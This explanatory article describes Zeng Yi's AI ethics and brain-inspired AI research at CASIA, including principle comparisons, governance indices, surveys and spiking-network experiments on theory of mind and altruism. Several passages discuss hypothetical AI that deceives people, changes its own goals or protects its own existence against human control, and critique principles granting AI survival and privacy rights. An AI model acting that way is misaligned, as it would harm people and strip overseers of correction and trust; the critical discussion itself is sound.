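# Zeng Yi's AI ethics and brain-inspired AI research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its relation to the National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition

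## Zeng Yi, his two research groups and the institute that houses them

Zeng Yi is a Chinese researcher in artificial intelligence (AI). At the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), in Beijing, he has directed a laboratory that builds AI modelled on the brain and a centre for the ethics and governance of AI. He has also advised the Chinese government and several United Nations bodies on AI policy. English-language papers usually print his name as Yi Zeng, so he can be confused with another AI safety researcher of that name in the United States.

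The Chinese Academy of Sciences is China's national research organisation and runs more than a hundred institutes. One of them, CASIA, was founded in 1956 and first worked on automatic control. It now does a good deal of AI research, including Zidong Taichu, a family of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) for text, images and audio, first released in 2021. From 1987 CASIA hosted the National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition (NLPR), whose researchers worked on computer vision, speech and biometrics. NLPR was a state key laboratory, meaning one that the Chinese state approves and funds. CASIA later combined it with another state key laboratory to form the State Key Laboratory of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Systems (MAIS).

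Zeng's university posts reflect his double interest. He has taught in both the School of Future Technology and the School of Humanities at the academy's own university, according to *Yi Zeng*, his profile on BrainCog Lab's website. His main post seems to have changed in 2026. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview from February, still lists him as a CASIA researcher. By 4 July he was a chair professor at Renmin University of China and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a report on the news site Guancha about his warning of human extinction. The report does not mention CASIA, so he may have left his posts there or may hold them alongside the new ones.

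### A laboratory for general intelligence

The Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab, or BrainCog Lab, opened in June 2013. Its main objective is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, by drawing on how the brain works. Its researchers use spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses over time, as nerve cells do, instead of the continuous values used in ordinary networks. They collect their methods in BrainCog, an open-source software platform, and use it to build AI and to simulate the brains of different animal species. The lab says its long-term goals are to explain human intelligence and its evolution, and to develop artificial brains for "conscious living AI" that shares a society with people.

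Zeng appears to mean those adjectives literally. In his undated lecture slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he asks how people can coexist with "natural and artificial living beings". He refers his audience to a 2023 paper on principles for symbiosis between natural life and living AI, which he wrote with Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun, both research fellows at the ethics centre. Zeng thus leads the ethics work while also trying to build general and eventually conscious machines, and his ethics staff write about how people should live with them.

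Fellows of the ethics centre have also co-written BrainCog Lab papers. Lu co-wrote one on how a robot could come to perceive its own body, and Dongcheng Zhao co-wrote one on evolving spiking networks.

### The ethics centre and the China-UK centre

The founding of the ethics centre is harder to date. The "about" page of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance lists CASIA as the centre's host but gives no founding year, and Zeng's profile lists him as "founding director", also without a year. Dates are available for an earlier body, the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance.

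That centre first appears in April 2019, in the ethics centre's short post *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019). The post set out plans to compare the AI ethics principles published by organisations around the world and to build technical models for low-risk, high-safety AI. The China-UK centre formally opened in Beijing on 4 November 2019, according to the ethics centre's *The Official Launch of ChinUK Centre for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019). Zeng led it with the philosopher Huw Price of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, and Price exchanged copies of a memorandum of understanding with Cheng-Lin Liu, a vice-president of CASIA.

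Neither centre's pages describe the change from one to the other, so their relationship has to be inferred by comparing them. The "about" page of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance repeats the China-UK post nearly sentence for sentence, but widens "Eastern and Western wisdom" to efforts across the world and changes "social good" to "ecology good". It keeps both research plans and adds a third, for governance platforms that help developers avoid technical and ethical risks. All six CASIA research fellows whom the international centre lists for the China-UK centre are also among the seven on its own *Team* page.

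Two further details help date the international centre. The "about" page lists the China-UK centre among the international centre's projects, along with a network on AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals that began in 2020. A biography of Zeng from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence must also date from 2020 or later, because it includes a UNESCO post he took up that year, yet it lists the China-UK centre and not the international one. This is weak evidence, since a short biography can leave things out. Still, most likely the China-UK centre came first and Zeng widened it, in 2020 or later, into an international centre that includes the British partnership as one of its projects.

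The partnership produced a joint paper in 2020 on barriers to cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics, joint workshops, and a series of translations that Zeng founded in 2021 with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who took over from Price as the Cambridge co-director. According to the Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University, the two launched an international research network on AI development and governance in 2025.

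Besides hosting Zeng's centre, CASIA leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, according to *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, by Beijing Normal University's Liu Chao Lab. Superalignment is the problem of keeping AI in accord with human values when it is more capable than people.

### Why Zeng combines the two

Zeng's argument for doing both starts from a complaint about present-day AI. In an interview before a lecture at Peking University in November 2025, which Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* summarises, he said that current systems are effective tools for processing information but lack real understanding. In his slides, he uses the same complaint against Alan Turing's idea that a machine which behaves as intelligently as a person is as intelligent as a person. Zeng thinks a machine can pass for intelligent without being so,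 and that such a machine may be very risky.

The complaint matters for safety because of how developers give models their values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that people would rate highly. In the February 2026 interview, which China Daily published in excerpts, Zeng told Peng Fei, a People's Daily commentator, that this method will probably be ineffective for superintelligence, by which he means AI that surpasses people in every respect and has a consciousness of its own. The published excerpts don't explain why, but he also expects many of such a system's thoughts and actions to be beyond human comprehension, which would make its answers hard for people to rate.

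His alternative is for AI to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism on its own rather than rely only on external rules. He says risks are minimized only when AI goes from "being ethically compliant to having morality".

A machine would need certain abilities before it could have morality in that sense, and this is where the laboratory comes in. The Zeng slides lay out a sequence. A system needs to perceive itself, and to tell itself from others. It can then work out what others think and feel (cognitive empathy) and share in their feelings (emotional empathy). Altruism grows out of empathy, and moral intuition, reasoning and decisions come after that. Beside the early steps Zeng puts his own laboratory's papers:

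- a robot that recognises itself in a mirror, from 2017
- a model of how one agent infers what another believes, from 2020
- a spiking network for robot pain, from 2022, as part of work on emotional empathy
- a model of the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel a fake hand as their own, from 2023

He labels the altruistic behaviour that has come of this "very initial".

Zeng draws the philosophy behind the sequence partly from Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty thinker who taught that people have an innate knowledge of good and evil and that truly knowing the good also means acting on it. If Wang is right about people, a machine that only obeys rules lacks something that even an uneducated person has. Zeng also told the Yenching Academy interviewer that the film *Artificial Intelligence* had influenced his whole career, as had a philosopher's question about what people owe to AI.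 In the film, scientists try to build an emotional machine by copying the structure of the brain. He advised the students to think big but start small, for instance by simulating a single neuron on the way to an AI with feelings.

At a forum in Beijing in July 2026, Zeng said roughly that the BrainCog Lab does long-term safety research and that rules and institutions have to limit the risks until it succeeds. 招, 刘 and 孔 (2026) reported his remarks for China News Service in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*. He argued that isolated defences cannot cover every risk, so a model needs both an inner architecture for self-perception and empathy and governance from outside. He added that his team had catalogued 176 kinds of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current large models, and he took the rest to be risks that have yet to surface. The count could equally mean that the models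 lack those other tendencies, and the report gives no details of the method that would show which reading is right.

The catalogue also points to the weakest step in the argument, the step from self-perception and empathy to safety. All 176 behaviours come from human beings, who already have both capacities. These make morality possible for people but do not make people safe, and it is unclear why a machine should do better, particularly one far more powerful than anybody it might harm. A machine with a self may also acquire interests to defend. Zeng himself asked in the February interview what would happen if superintelligence turned out "super-malevolent", and on one of his slides he warns of self-evolving AI that exploits human limitations, changes its own goals, or deceives and destroys people without their noticing. The same slide presents his laboratory's evolving spiking network, published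 in 2023, as near-term progress. That network evolves circuits for solving AI problems, which is very far from the scenario he warns of, but it is a step in that direction.

His public advice also does not always fit the laboratory's long-term goal of AI as a conscious partner in a shared society. At the World Peace Forum in July 2026, according to 观察者网, he said that AI should be a tool that assists people and never decides for them, because nobody can build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe. The two positions are compatible only as stages, with human control for today's systems and partnership for a kind of machine that nobody has yet built. His Peking University interview supports that reading. He described three possible futures for AI, as tool, partner or adversary, and said that the outcome depends above all on how people choose to build it today.

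Zeng has consistently supported slowing AI development. In 2023 he signed both the open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that has long warned of that risk. In February 2026 he argued again for slowing down to lay a foundation for safety. He doesn't think safety has to require much loss of performance, though. In *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (2026), a November interview with the Chinese news site Guangming Online, he said safety was an exception to the Chinese proverb that one cannot have both the fish and the bear's paw. He claimed, without giving figures, that research, including his own team's, had made a model highly safe with no real loss in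 its ability to solve problems.

### Public roles

Zeng brings these views to many committees. The start dates below come mainly from BrainCog Lab's *Advisory and Working Groups*. The UN created its advisory body in October 2023.

| Body | Zeng's role since | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| China's National Governance Committee of Next Generation AI (Ministry of Science and Technology) | 2019 | Probably current; on his biography in April 2025 |
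| World Health Organization expert group on AI in health | 2019 | Probably current; on his biography in April 2025 |
| UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on AI ethics | 2020 | Main task over: UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021 |
| UNESCO expert group on carrying out that recommendation | 2022 | No end date on the laboratory's list |
| UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI | 2023 | Over: it delivered its final report in September 2024 |
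| World Internet Conference, specialised committee on AI | 2024 | Current; he was its chair in November 2026 |

Biographies are a poor guide to which posts are current. Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), from April of that year, still lists him as an expert of the UN advisory body seven months after its final report. The same biography lists his roles on the national committee and in the WHO group, so the evidence shows only that he probably still holds them.

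The national committee is the closest of these to Chinese rule-making. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Zeng was one of the main drafters of China's national governance principles for AI and led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a notice on CASIA's website about his appearance on the state broadcaster CGTN to discuss the national principles. Since 2021 he has also chaired the Chinese Academy of Sciences' ethics committee for information technology and AI. That post matters for CASIA because the academy is its parent body, although the title alone doesn't show which projects the committee has examined or changed.

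He also speaks to foreign politicians. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, records that he was on a panel about existential risk from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026. His proposals at such events have become more practical. In the November interview with Guangming Online, he wanted governments to treat safety as a public service by warning companies of hazards and helping to fix them. He also wanted countries to notify one another of serious AI incidents so that each would not have to build its own safeguards from scratch.

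### What kinds of evidence exist

Judging the two groups takes several kinds of evidence, because a seat on a committee does not show that anybody followed the advice, and a mission statement does not show that a laboratory can do what it promises. Texts and opinion surveys, such as the ethics centre's comparisons of published AI principles, show what the groups advocate and what other people think of it. Simulations and experiments show what they can build, usually on a small scale. Institutional records (staff lists, laboratory memberships and official announcements) show who belongs to what and who works beside whom.

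None of these alone shows influence on other laboratories. The engineers behind Zidong Taichu could work in the same institute as Zeng, agree with all his principles and admire his robots, and still train their models as they would have without him. Showing influence would require more direct evidence, such as a model developer adopting one of the groups' methods or a project changing after the groups reviewed it.

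## Comparing and writing AI principles: evidence from texts and surveys

By 2018 more than two dozen companies, public bodies and research organisations had published lists of principles for AI. The CASIA researchers Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared these lists by counting words. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, they presented the method and an online platform, both called LAIP. They argued that no single list is complete, so combining the lists is better than choosing one.

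### How LAIP works

The researchers collected 27 statements of principles: 13 from academia and non-profit groups, 4 from governments and 10 from industry. They took the title of each principle and enough of the surrounding text to make it understandable. They left out technical standards and older rules for robots.

They then chose ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI or superintelligence. They picked a few keywords for each topic by hand, such as "fairness", "justice", "bias", "discrimination" and "prejudice" for fairness.

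Organisations use different words for the same idea, so the next step was to expand the keywords. The researchers used word2vec, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers (a vector), with similar vectors for words that appear in similar contexts. Their vectors came from Google, which had trained them on news. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors *u* and *v*:

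cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. For each keyword, the researchers ranked other words by similarity and kept only those above the first word that obviously differed in meaning from the keyword. For "fairness", they added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". The cut-off is a personal judgement, so another team could end up with somewhat different lists.

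A statement's topic coverage is the share of the ten topics for which it contains at least one keyword. The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018 cover 8 of the 10 (80%), which places them joint seventh. They rank only 16th by keywords because they don't go into much detail. The software company SAP's principles rank higher by keywords (10th) than by topics (joint 14th).

One of the 27 statements covered all ten topics, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that no list is complete. Two years later, Zeng reported in a set of slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, that no statement covered more than 70% of a set of "finer topics". Completeness therefore depends on how finely the topics are divided, and any short document will leave some out if the division is fine enough.

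### What the counts can support

Companies mentioned collaboration more than the other publishers, but mentioned security and privacy less. Governments mentioned security more, but mentioned accountability significantly less than the academic and non-profit group. Zeng and colleagues guess that companies avoid privacy and security because these subjects are sensitive for them.

These differences are weak evidence. Two of the four government statements come from the same Japanese ministry, the other two come from a House of Lords committee and an EU ethics advisory group, and none comes from China or the United States. The ten industry statements come from only eight organisations, because IBM and Microsoft appear twice each. The academic and non-profit group includes the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies. Comparing three pairs of groups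 on ten topics also allows thirty comparisons. One or two of these would pass the paper's threshold (p < 0.05) by chance, and the paper mentions no correction for this.

The researchers also do not explain how they found the 27 statements. In a similar comparison of ethics guidelines, Jobin and colleagues (2019) recorded whether each document came from a web search, a page of links or another document's citations, which lets readers look for gaps in the collection.

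Counting words has a more basic limit, because a document can mention a topic without committing to anything. A company that dismissed superintelligence as a fantasy would get the same credit for the topic as one with a detailed plan for it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that words are also ambiguous. For example, "race" can refer to an arms race (collaboration) or to racial bias (fairness). Their hand-picked keywords don't include "race", but they do include "test", which counts towards safety whatever the test is for.

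The paper ends with three recommendations, which its counts support to very different degrees. Zeng and colleagues want academia and industry to strengthen their work on safety, but none of the differences they discuss between publishers concerns safety. They also want long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence, and the counts do support this, since most of the statements mention neither.

Their last recommendation is to move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" design, which would consider both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems". None of the ten topics measures harmony, so the recommendation must rest on the researchers' own views. Zeng had already written a list of this kind, the Harmonious AI Principles. It is hosted at a CASIA web address, and the ethics centre names him as its author in *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, the centre's list of such documents.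 He therefore scored his own text, which the LAIP paper doesn't disclose. Its joint seventh place hardly suggests favouritism, but readers of the recommendation should have known that he wrote it.

The database had grown to at least 76 statements by October 2020, according to Zeng's slides. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) gives a count of more than 100. Younas, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, argues that cultures create ethical values together through contact, and finds "deep ethical convergence" in the database. Younas bases this finding on "our own interpretive reading" of LAIP's keyword categories, which identifies ten shared themes, including fairness, privacy and human dignity.

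This is close to circular, because LAIP's researchers chose the categories to find what the statements have in common. Younas also gives no counts to show how widely each theme appears, and acknowledges that fairness may mean equity in one tradition, social harmony in another and divine justice in a third. Shared vocabulary makes it easier for people from these traditions to talk to each other, but they could still disagree about nearly every actual case.

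### The Beijing AI Principles

Zeng soon had a chance to act on his recommendations when he led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May 2019. CASIA, Peking University and Tsinghua University endorsed them the same day. Seven of the fifteen principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance.

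The "Control Risks" principle calls for continuous efforts to improve the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems. "Long-term Planning" encourages research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and strategic designs to keep AI beneficial. Most of the 27 earlier statements had left out this planning. Both principles are very general, and neither sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop or names anyone to check, but another principle calls for more specific guidelines in each field.

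The document would score 100% for topic coverage on LAIP's own measure because it has words for all ten topics, provided that the expanded list counts "accountable" under accountability. But a developer could endorse every line of it without changing anything, so high topic coverage is little evidence of commitment.

The Beijing principles are still largely human-centred. Under the "For Humanity" principle, AI research should serve humanity and conform to human values. "Optimizing Symbiosis", Zeng's phrase for harmony between people and AI, appears only as a philosophy for cooperation in governance.

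### Symbiosis and human priority

Zeng and his colleagues went much further in their 2023 *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, which describe a future society with at least nine forms of life, including people, animals, plants, digital copies of people, AGI and superintelligence. Eleven principles apply to AGI and superintelligence, six to people and five to both.

Some of these limit what people may do. People should not threaten the survival of AGI or superintelligence as groups, even for humanity's overall benefit, unless those groups pose "an extreme existential risk". People should respect an AI's privacy if it poses no actual challenge to human safety. AI should also take part in making the society's laws.

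A critic could fairly object that this weakens human priority and, with it, safety. The engineering association IEEE took the opposite position in one of the 27 statements, saying that for the foreseeable future AI "should always be subordinate to human judgment and control". Read literally, the survival principle would forbid people to eliminate superintelligence even if it did enormous damage, as long as human existence was not at stake. The privacy principle also has a practical problem, because finding out whether an AI threatens human safety may require inspecting exactly what it wants to keep private. The drafters do require the AI to explain itself, but people could not rely much on an explanation from a deceptive system.

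One reasonable reply is that these protections don't apply to today's AI, which the drafters class as "machine intelligence" that has no life and serves the other forms. IEEE also limited its rule to the foreseeable future. Even for living AI, the drafters put human safety first in several places. AGI and superintelligence must obey the law, must not harm people or stand by while they come to harm, and may protect their own existence only if this endangers nobody else. China's national governance principles of June 2019, which Zeng helped to write, likewise put "human-machine harmony" in the same clause as human welfare and respect for human rights.

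The drafters also reply on moral grounds that if a machine were conscious, people would need to justify keeping it subordinate forever, and might not be able to if it were much more intelligent than they are. They add that if people cannot live in harmony with existing forms of life, new forms are less likely to live in harmony with people.

In his 2020 slides, Zeng traces the idea of harmony to Confucian thought, the Japanese concept of *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu. He explains *wa* as putting a harmonious community above personal interests, which is roughly what the critic fears once the community includes a superintelligence. Younas adds that many traditions have stories of powerful newcomers that do not end in catastrophe. Such stories may affect how people receive a powerful machine, but they are not evidence of how it would behave.

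On balance, the reply succeeds for present-day AI but is much weaker for the machines the principles are meant for. The drafters expect superintelligence to surpass people in empathy and altruism because it surpasses them in every cognitive ability. But altruism depends on motive, and a very capable machine could understand people perfectly without caring about them. The drafters also partly created the conflict themselves, because another of their principles is that developers should gradually create conscious AI. If developers never did so, they would have no conscious machine's interests to weigh against human ones.

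### A survey on strong AI

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey on whether to build strong AI at all, a term they use for both AGI and superintelligence. They collected 1,032 valid responses in China between 18 May and 14 July 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The survey was online and open to anybody, and the researchers shared the link through the messaging service WeChat. They also surveyed 63 experts with academic honours, invited through four Chinese AI and computing organisations.

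About 29% of the participants were AI scholars or developers, 27% worked in other natural sciences and 5% in the humanities and social sciences. The rest had other professions. The main results were these:

| View of strong AI | All participants | Participants with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| It can be achieved | Over 76% of those working in AI | 81% |
| It should be developed | 77% | 79% |
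| It poses an existential risk to people | 68% | 72% |
| It can coexist harmoniously with people | 69% | 69% |
| People are willing to coexist harmoniously with it | 69% | 76% |

If nearly everybody answered both questions, at least 45% thought both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that somebody should develop it. These views need not contradict each other, because respondents weren't asked how probable the risk was. Someone who put the danger at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both have said yes.

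The sample can't show what share of the Chinese public, or of Chinese AI researchers, held these views. People who chose to answer an online survey about strong AI were probably more interested in it than most, and many will have come through the researchers' own contacts. Some groups were also very small. Support for developing strong AI was lowest in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%, or about 35 of 55 people. Zeng and Sun call the honoured experts' belief in people's willingness to coexist "clearly higher" than average, although the gap is about four people.

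Their comparison with foreign forecasts has a worse problem. They report that about 89% of participants chose a date for strong AI up to and including "after 2120", and conclude that Chinese expectations are somewhat later than those in an earlier survey, where 90% of AI scholars expected it by around 2109. But "after 2120" has no end date, so the 89% includes everyone who expected strong AI at any time, and it can't be used to determine when 90% of participants expected it to arrive.

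Zeng and Sun also observe that preventing strong AI would go against the majority's view. This was true of their participants in 2021, but majority support doesn't show whether the view was right.

### The AGILE Index

Since 2023 the group has also been scoring governments. In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) rated 14 countries on 39 indicators. The United States came first with 72.3 points out of 100, followed by China with 68.5 and Singapore with 66.4. The second edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), appears to be the latest. It covers 40 countries and 43 indicators, and ranks China first and the United States second.

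The index has four pillars: the level of AI development, the environment for governance, the instruments of governance (strategies, laws and so on) and the effectiveness of governance. The overall score is their simple average. This fits badly with the index's stated principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". A country with 90 points for development and 10 for instruments gets the same total from those two pillars as a country with 50 for each, though the first has the mismatch that the principle is meant to prevent. A quarter of the score also rewards the size of a country's AI sector, which is not a measure of governance.

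Many of the indicators share LAIP's weakness. A national AI strategy gets 100 points if it addresses ethics, however well or badly, and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers identify papers on AI governance by keywords in their titles, such as "privacy". Such papers made up 3–4% of AI publications in the first edition and up to 14% in the second. The researchers had also revised the keywords and widened the range of themes, so the rise may be only partly real.

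The effectiveness pillar mostly covers things other than whether governance works, including public trust in AI, the proportion of women among AI researchers, contributions to open-source software and the number of governance papers. None of these shows whether a law prevented any harm, and trust may be high where people have heard little about the risks. China scored highest on the pillar in 2024, with 82 points.

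Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall to second place mainly to a more lenient trend in AI legislation, including the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But in their appendix, the United States is an example of a country that earns the full 100 points for comprehensive AI law, so it's unclear which indicator fell. The larger sample could also have contributed. The basic formula converts a country's raw figure *x* to 50 + 25(*x* − μ)/σ, where μ is the average across all the countries and σ measures their spread. Adding 26 countries changes both, and therefore how much each indicator contributes to the gap between any two countries.

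Zeng also has a stake in the result, as he did with LAIP, because the 2024 edition gives credit to governments that have issued AI principles, and he helped write China's.

The index is still a useful, organised record of which countries have strategies, laws and international commitments. It has also attracted some notice abroad. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) lists it beside indices from Stanford University and Oxford Insights. Other indices have similar limits. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the methodology of a rival index, states that the index does not directly assess whether governance measures are effective. African Wireless Comms (2026) reports that, in that index, 78% of the responsible-AI frameworks in the Global South and 42% of those in the Global North are non-binding.

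Rankings also vary by index. In July 2026, another Chinese index put the United States first and China second, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

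## Brain-inspired AI and experiments on safe behaviour

Zeng's approach to safe AI depends on machines that can tell themselves from others and care what happens to those others. The BrainCog Lab's simulations are a better test of whether anybody knows how to build such a machine, which comparing documents can't show. The simulations start with a single nerve cell.

### Spiking neurons

A spiking neuron builds up a voltage and sends out its pulse, or spike, when the voltage reaches a threshold. The lab mostly uses the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

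τ d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *I*

Here *V* is the voltage, *I* is the input and τ sets how quickly the neuron responds. The −*V* term is the leak, which drains the voltage faster the higher it gets.

Suppose *V* starts at 0, τ is 10 milliseconds and the threshold is 1. For a steady input the solution is *V*(*t*) = *I*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)), so the voltage climbs towards *I* but never passes it. An input of 1.5 brings it to 1 when e^(−*t*/10) = 1/3, at *t* = 10 ln 3, or about 11 milliseconds. The neuron then fires, resets to 0 and starts again. An input of 3 makes it fire about every 4 milliseconds. With an input of 0.8, the voltage levels off at 0.8 and the neuron never fires.

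The all-or-nothing spike makes these networks difficult to train. Developers usually train a neural network by calculating how a tiny change in each connection would change the error, and that calculation needs smooth functions. They can substitute a smooth approximation of the spike during training, or use spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a learning rule borrowed from biology. Under this rule, the connection from neuron A to neuron B strengthens if A fires just before B and weakens if A fires just after B.

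That rule picks up patterns but takes no account of whether the network did anything useful. The reward-modulated version does. Each connection keeps a fading record of its recent spike timing, called an eligibility trace (*e*), and a reward (*r*) that arrives later turns the record into a lasting change in the connection's strength (*w*). Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks*, write this as:

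d*w*/d*t* = *r* · *e*

A connection that helped cause a rewarded action still has a positive trace when the reward arrives, so it gets stronger. A negative reward weakens it. In the brain, dopamine seems to serve as the reward signal *r*.

### The BrainCog software

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the lab's software in *BrainCog*, a preprint that the journal *Patterns* published in 2023. Existing tools, they argued, were good either at simulating brains or at training spiking networks for practical tasks, and they wanted one that did both. BrainCog supplies five models of a neuron, five learning rules and four ways of turning data into spikes. Users combine these into models of brain areas and then into circuits, which the researchers match to 28 areas of the mammalian brain. The circuits cover five groups of functions:

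- perception and learning, such as recognising images
- decision making, such as playing the game Flappy Bird or steering a drone
- motor control, such as moving a robot's arms to play the piano
- knowledge representation and reasoning, such as memorising melodies
- social cognition, such as recognising oneself in a mirror or predicting what others will do

BrainCog often matches the brain only loosely. In people, the anterior cingulate cortex helps evaluate another person's situation. BrainCog's counterpart is a single layer of spiking neurons that outputs "safe" or "unsafe".

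The whole-brain simulations stay closer to biology, because the researchers built them from anatomical data:

| Brain | Areas | Simulated neurons | Share of the real brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 213 | About 81,000 | Not given |
| Macaque | 383 | 1.21 billion | 1/5 |
| Human | 246 | 0.86 billion | 1/100 |

Zeng and colleagues show these three networks firing, but don't report that any of them can perceive, remember or decide anything. The human model has 2.5 trillion connections, so size alone evidently doesn't produce these abilities.

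The paper also reports results on narrower tasks. One spiking network classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for a conventionally trained spiking network. The researchers report that it also used about 27 times less energy than an ordinary network of the same structure. Another spiking network, trained to recognise handwritten digits from only ten samples, reached 51.5% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for an ordinary network.

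These were respectable results for spiking networks in 2022, but the tests were easy. The researchers acknowledged at the time that directly trained spiking networks did worse than ordinary ones with large networks and complex data. The gap with mainstream deep learning remains wide. *Spiking representation learning for associative memories*, a later paper by other researchers, still lists robust learning among the things spiking networks lack. To evaluate the most advanced AI in 2026, Zeng's group tested 22 large language models, all products of mainstream deep learning.

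The lab has kept adding to BrainCog, but some of the newer work barely needs spiking neurons. The code now includes a 2025 experiment on altruism whose main version runs on an ordinary, non-spiking neural network.

### An agent that predicts danger to others

The altruism work grew out of an earlier test that the lab calls the AI Safety Risks Experiment. The test concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, believe and want. Zhao and colleagues built a simple version of this ability for an agent in a grid world, a simulated board of squares with walls.

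The agent starts with a map of the squares visible from another agent's position. It overlays this on a map of where everything is to work out what the other agent can see. It then infers the other agent's style of behaviour from past moves, predicts its next move and classifies the resulting position as safe or unsafe. The prediction network learns by reward-modulated plasticity, with a positive reward for correct predictions and a negative one for wrong ones.

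In the test, a green agent watches two others move through two environments. In a slightly different third environment, walls at a crossing block the agents' view, so they may collide. With the theory-of-mind network, the green agent predicts the danger and acts to protect another agent, but without the network it fails to help. Zeng and colleagues show this contrast through examples, without success rates for the two conditions.

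The result makes sense, since an agent can't prevent a collision it doesn't see coming. But an agent that wanted the collision could use the same prediction, so the motive to help must come from something other than prediction.

Other researchers tested this directly in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), with simulated agents that each had to keep their own internal state in balance and could share food. The agents shared reliably only when the experimenters linked their internal states, so that one agent's need also affected the other, and not when they could only perceive a partner's need.

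### Smashing the vat

In their experiment, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the motive. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* takes its scenario from an old Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in.

The agent moves around a grid of 35 squares, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 0.01 for each step. It can smash any vats next to it. In some layouts, another agent, standing in for a person, is stuck inside a vat. The task reward includes no points for a rescue and no penalty for breaking a vat, apart from the time it takes.

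The researchers then generated many random reward functions to serve as imaginary goals. The agent learned from its ordinary moves how much of each imaginary reward it could collect from any situation, an estimate written *Q*ᵢ for imaginary goal *i*. An agent that walks into a vat can't get out for the rest of the episode, so it learns that it can achieve very little from inside one, whatever the goal.

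To judge an action *a*, the agent puts itself in the other's position and compares the action with doing nothing:

*R*(empathy) = average over *i* of [*Q*ᵢ(other's state, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(other's state, nothing)]

Freeing somebody from a vat opens up many possibilities for them, so the term is positive. A similar term, *R*(side effects), measures how far an action closes off the agent's own possibilities, and it discourages pointless smashing. The agent trains on a weighted total:

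*R*(total) = [*R*(task) − α*R*(side effects) + β*R*(empathy)] / [(α + β)/2]

The researchers compared the full method with versions that left out one or both of the added terms. The results below are averages over the last 100 training episodes.

| Layout and measure | Task reward only | With side-effect term | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way: vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
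| Person in a vat on the shortest route: rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat off the route: rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Several vats, detour needed: rescued | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

A high rescue rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is concerned for others. The agent in the second row had no such concern, but it rescued the person nearly every time because the vat stood in its way. Only the layouts that required a detour showed how it differed from agents with concern for others. Similarly, Empathy DQN, an earlier method by other researchers, did well when the trapped person was near the agent's route and poorly otherwise.

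The method therefore works in its test environment. Tong and colleagues call the resulting behaviour autonomous, which is true in the sense that nobody specified a reward for rescue. But they did write concern for others into the reward and choose its weight, β. With a negative β, the same agent would be rewarded for keeping people in vats. When they set both weights as low as 1, the agent went back to smashing empty vats to take a shortcut.

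The method also assumes that what is bad for the agent is bad for everyone else. This is safe to assume when someone is stuck in a vat, but the agent would also rescue someone who had climbed in to hide.

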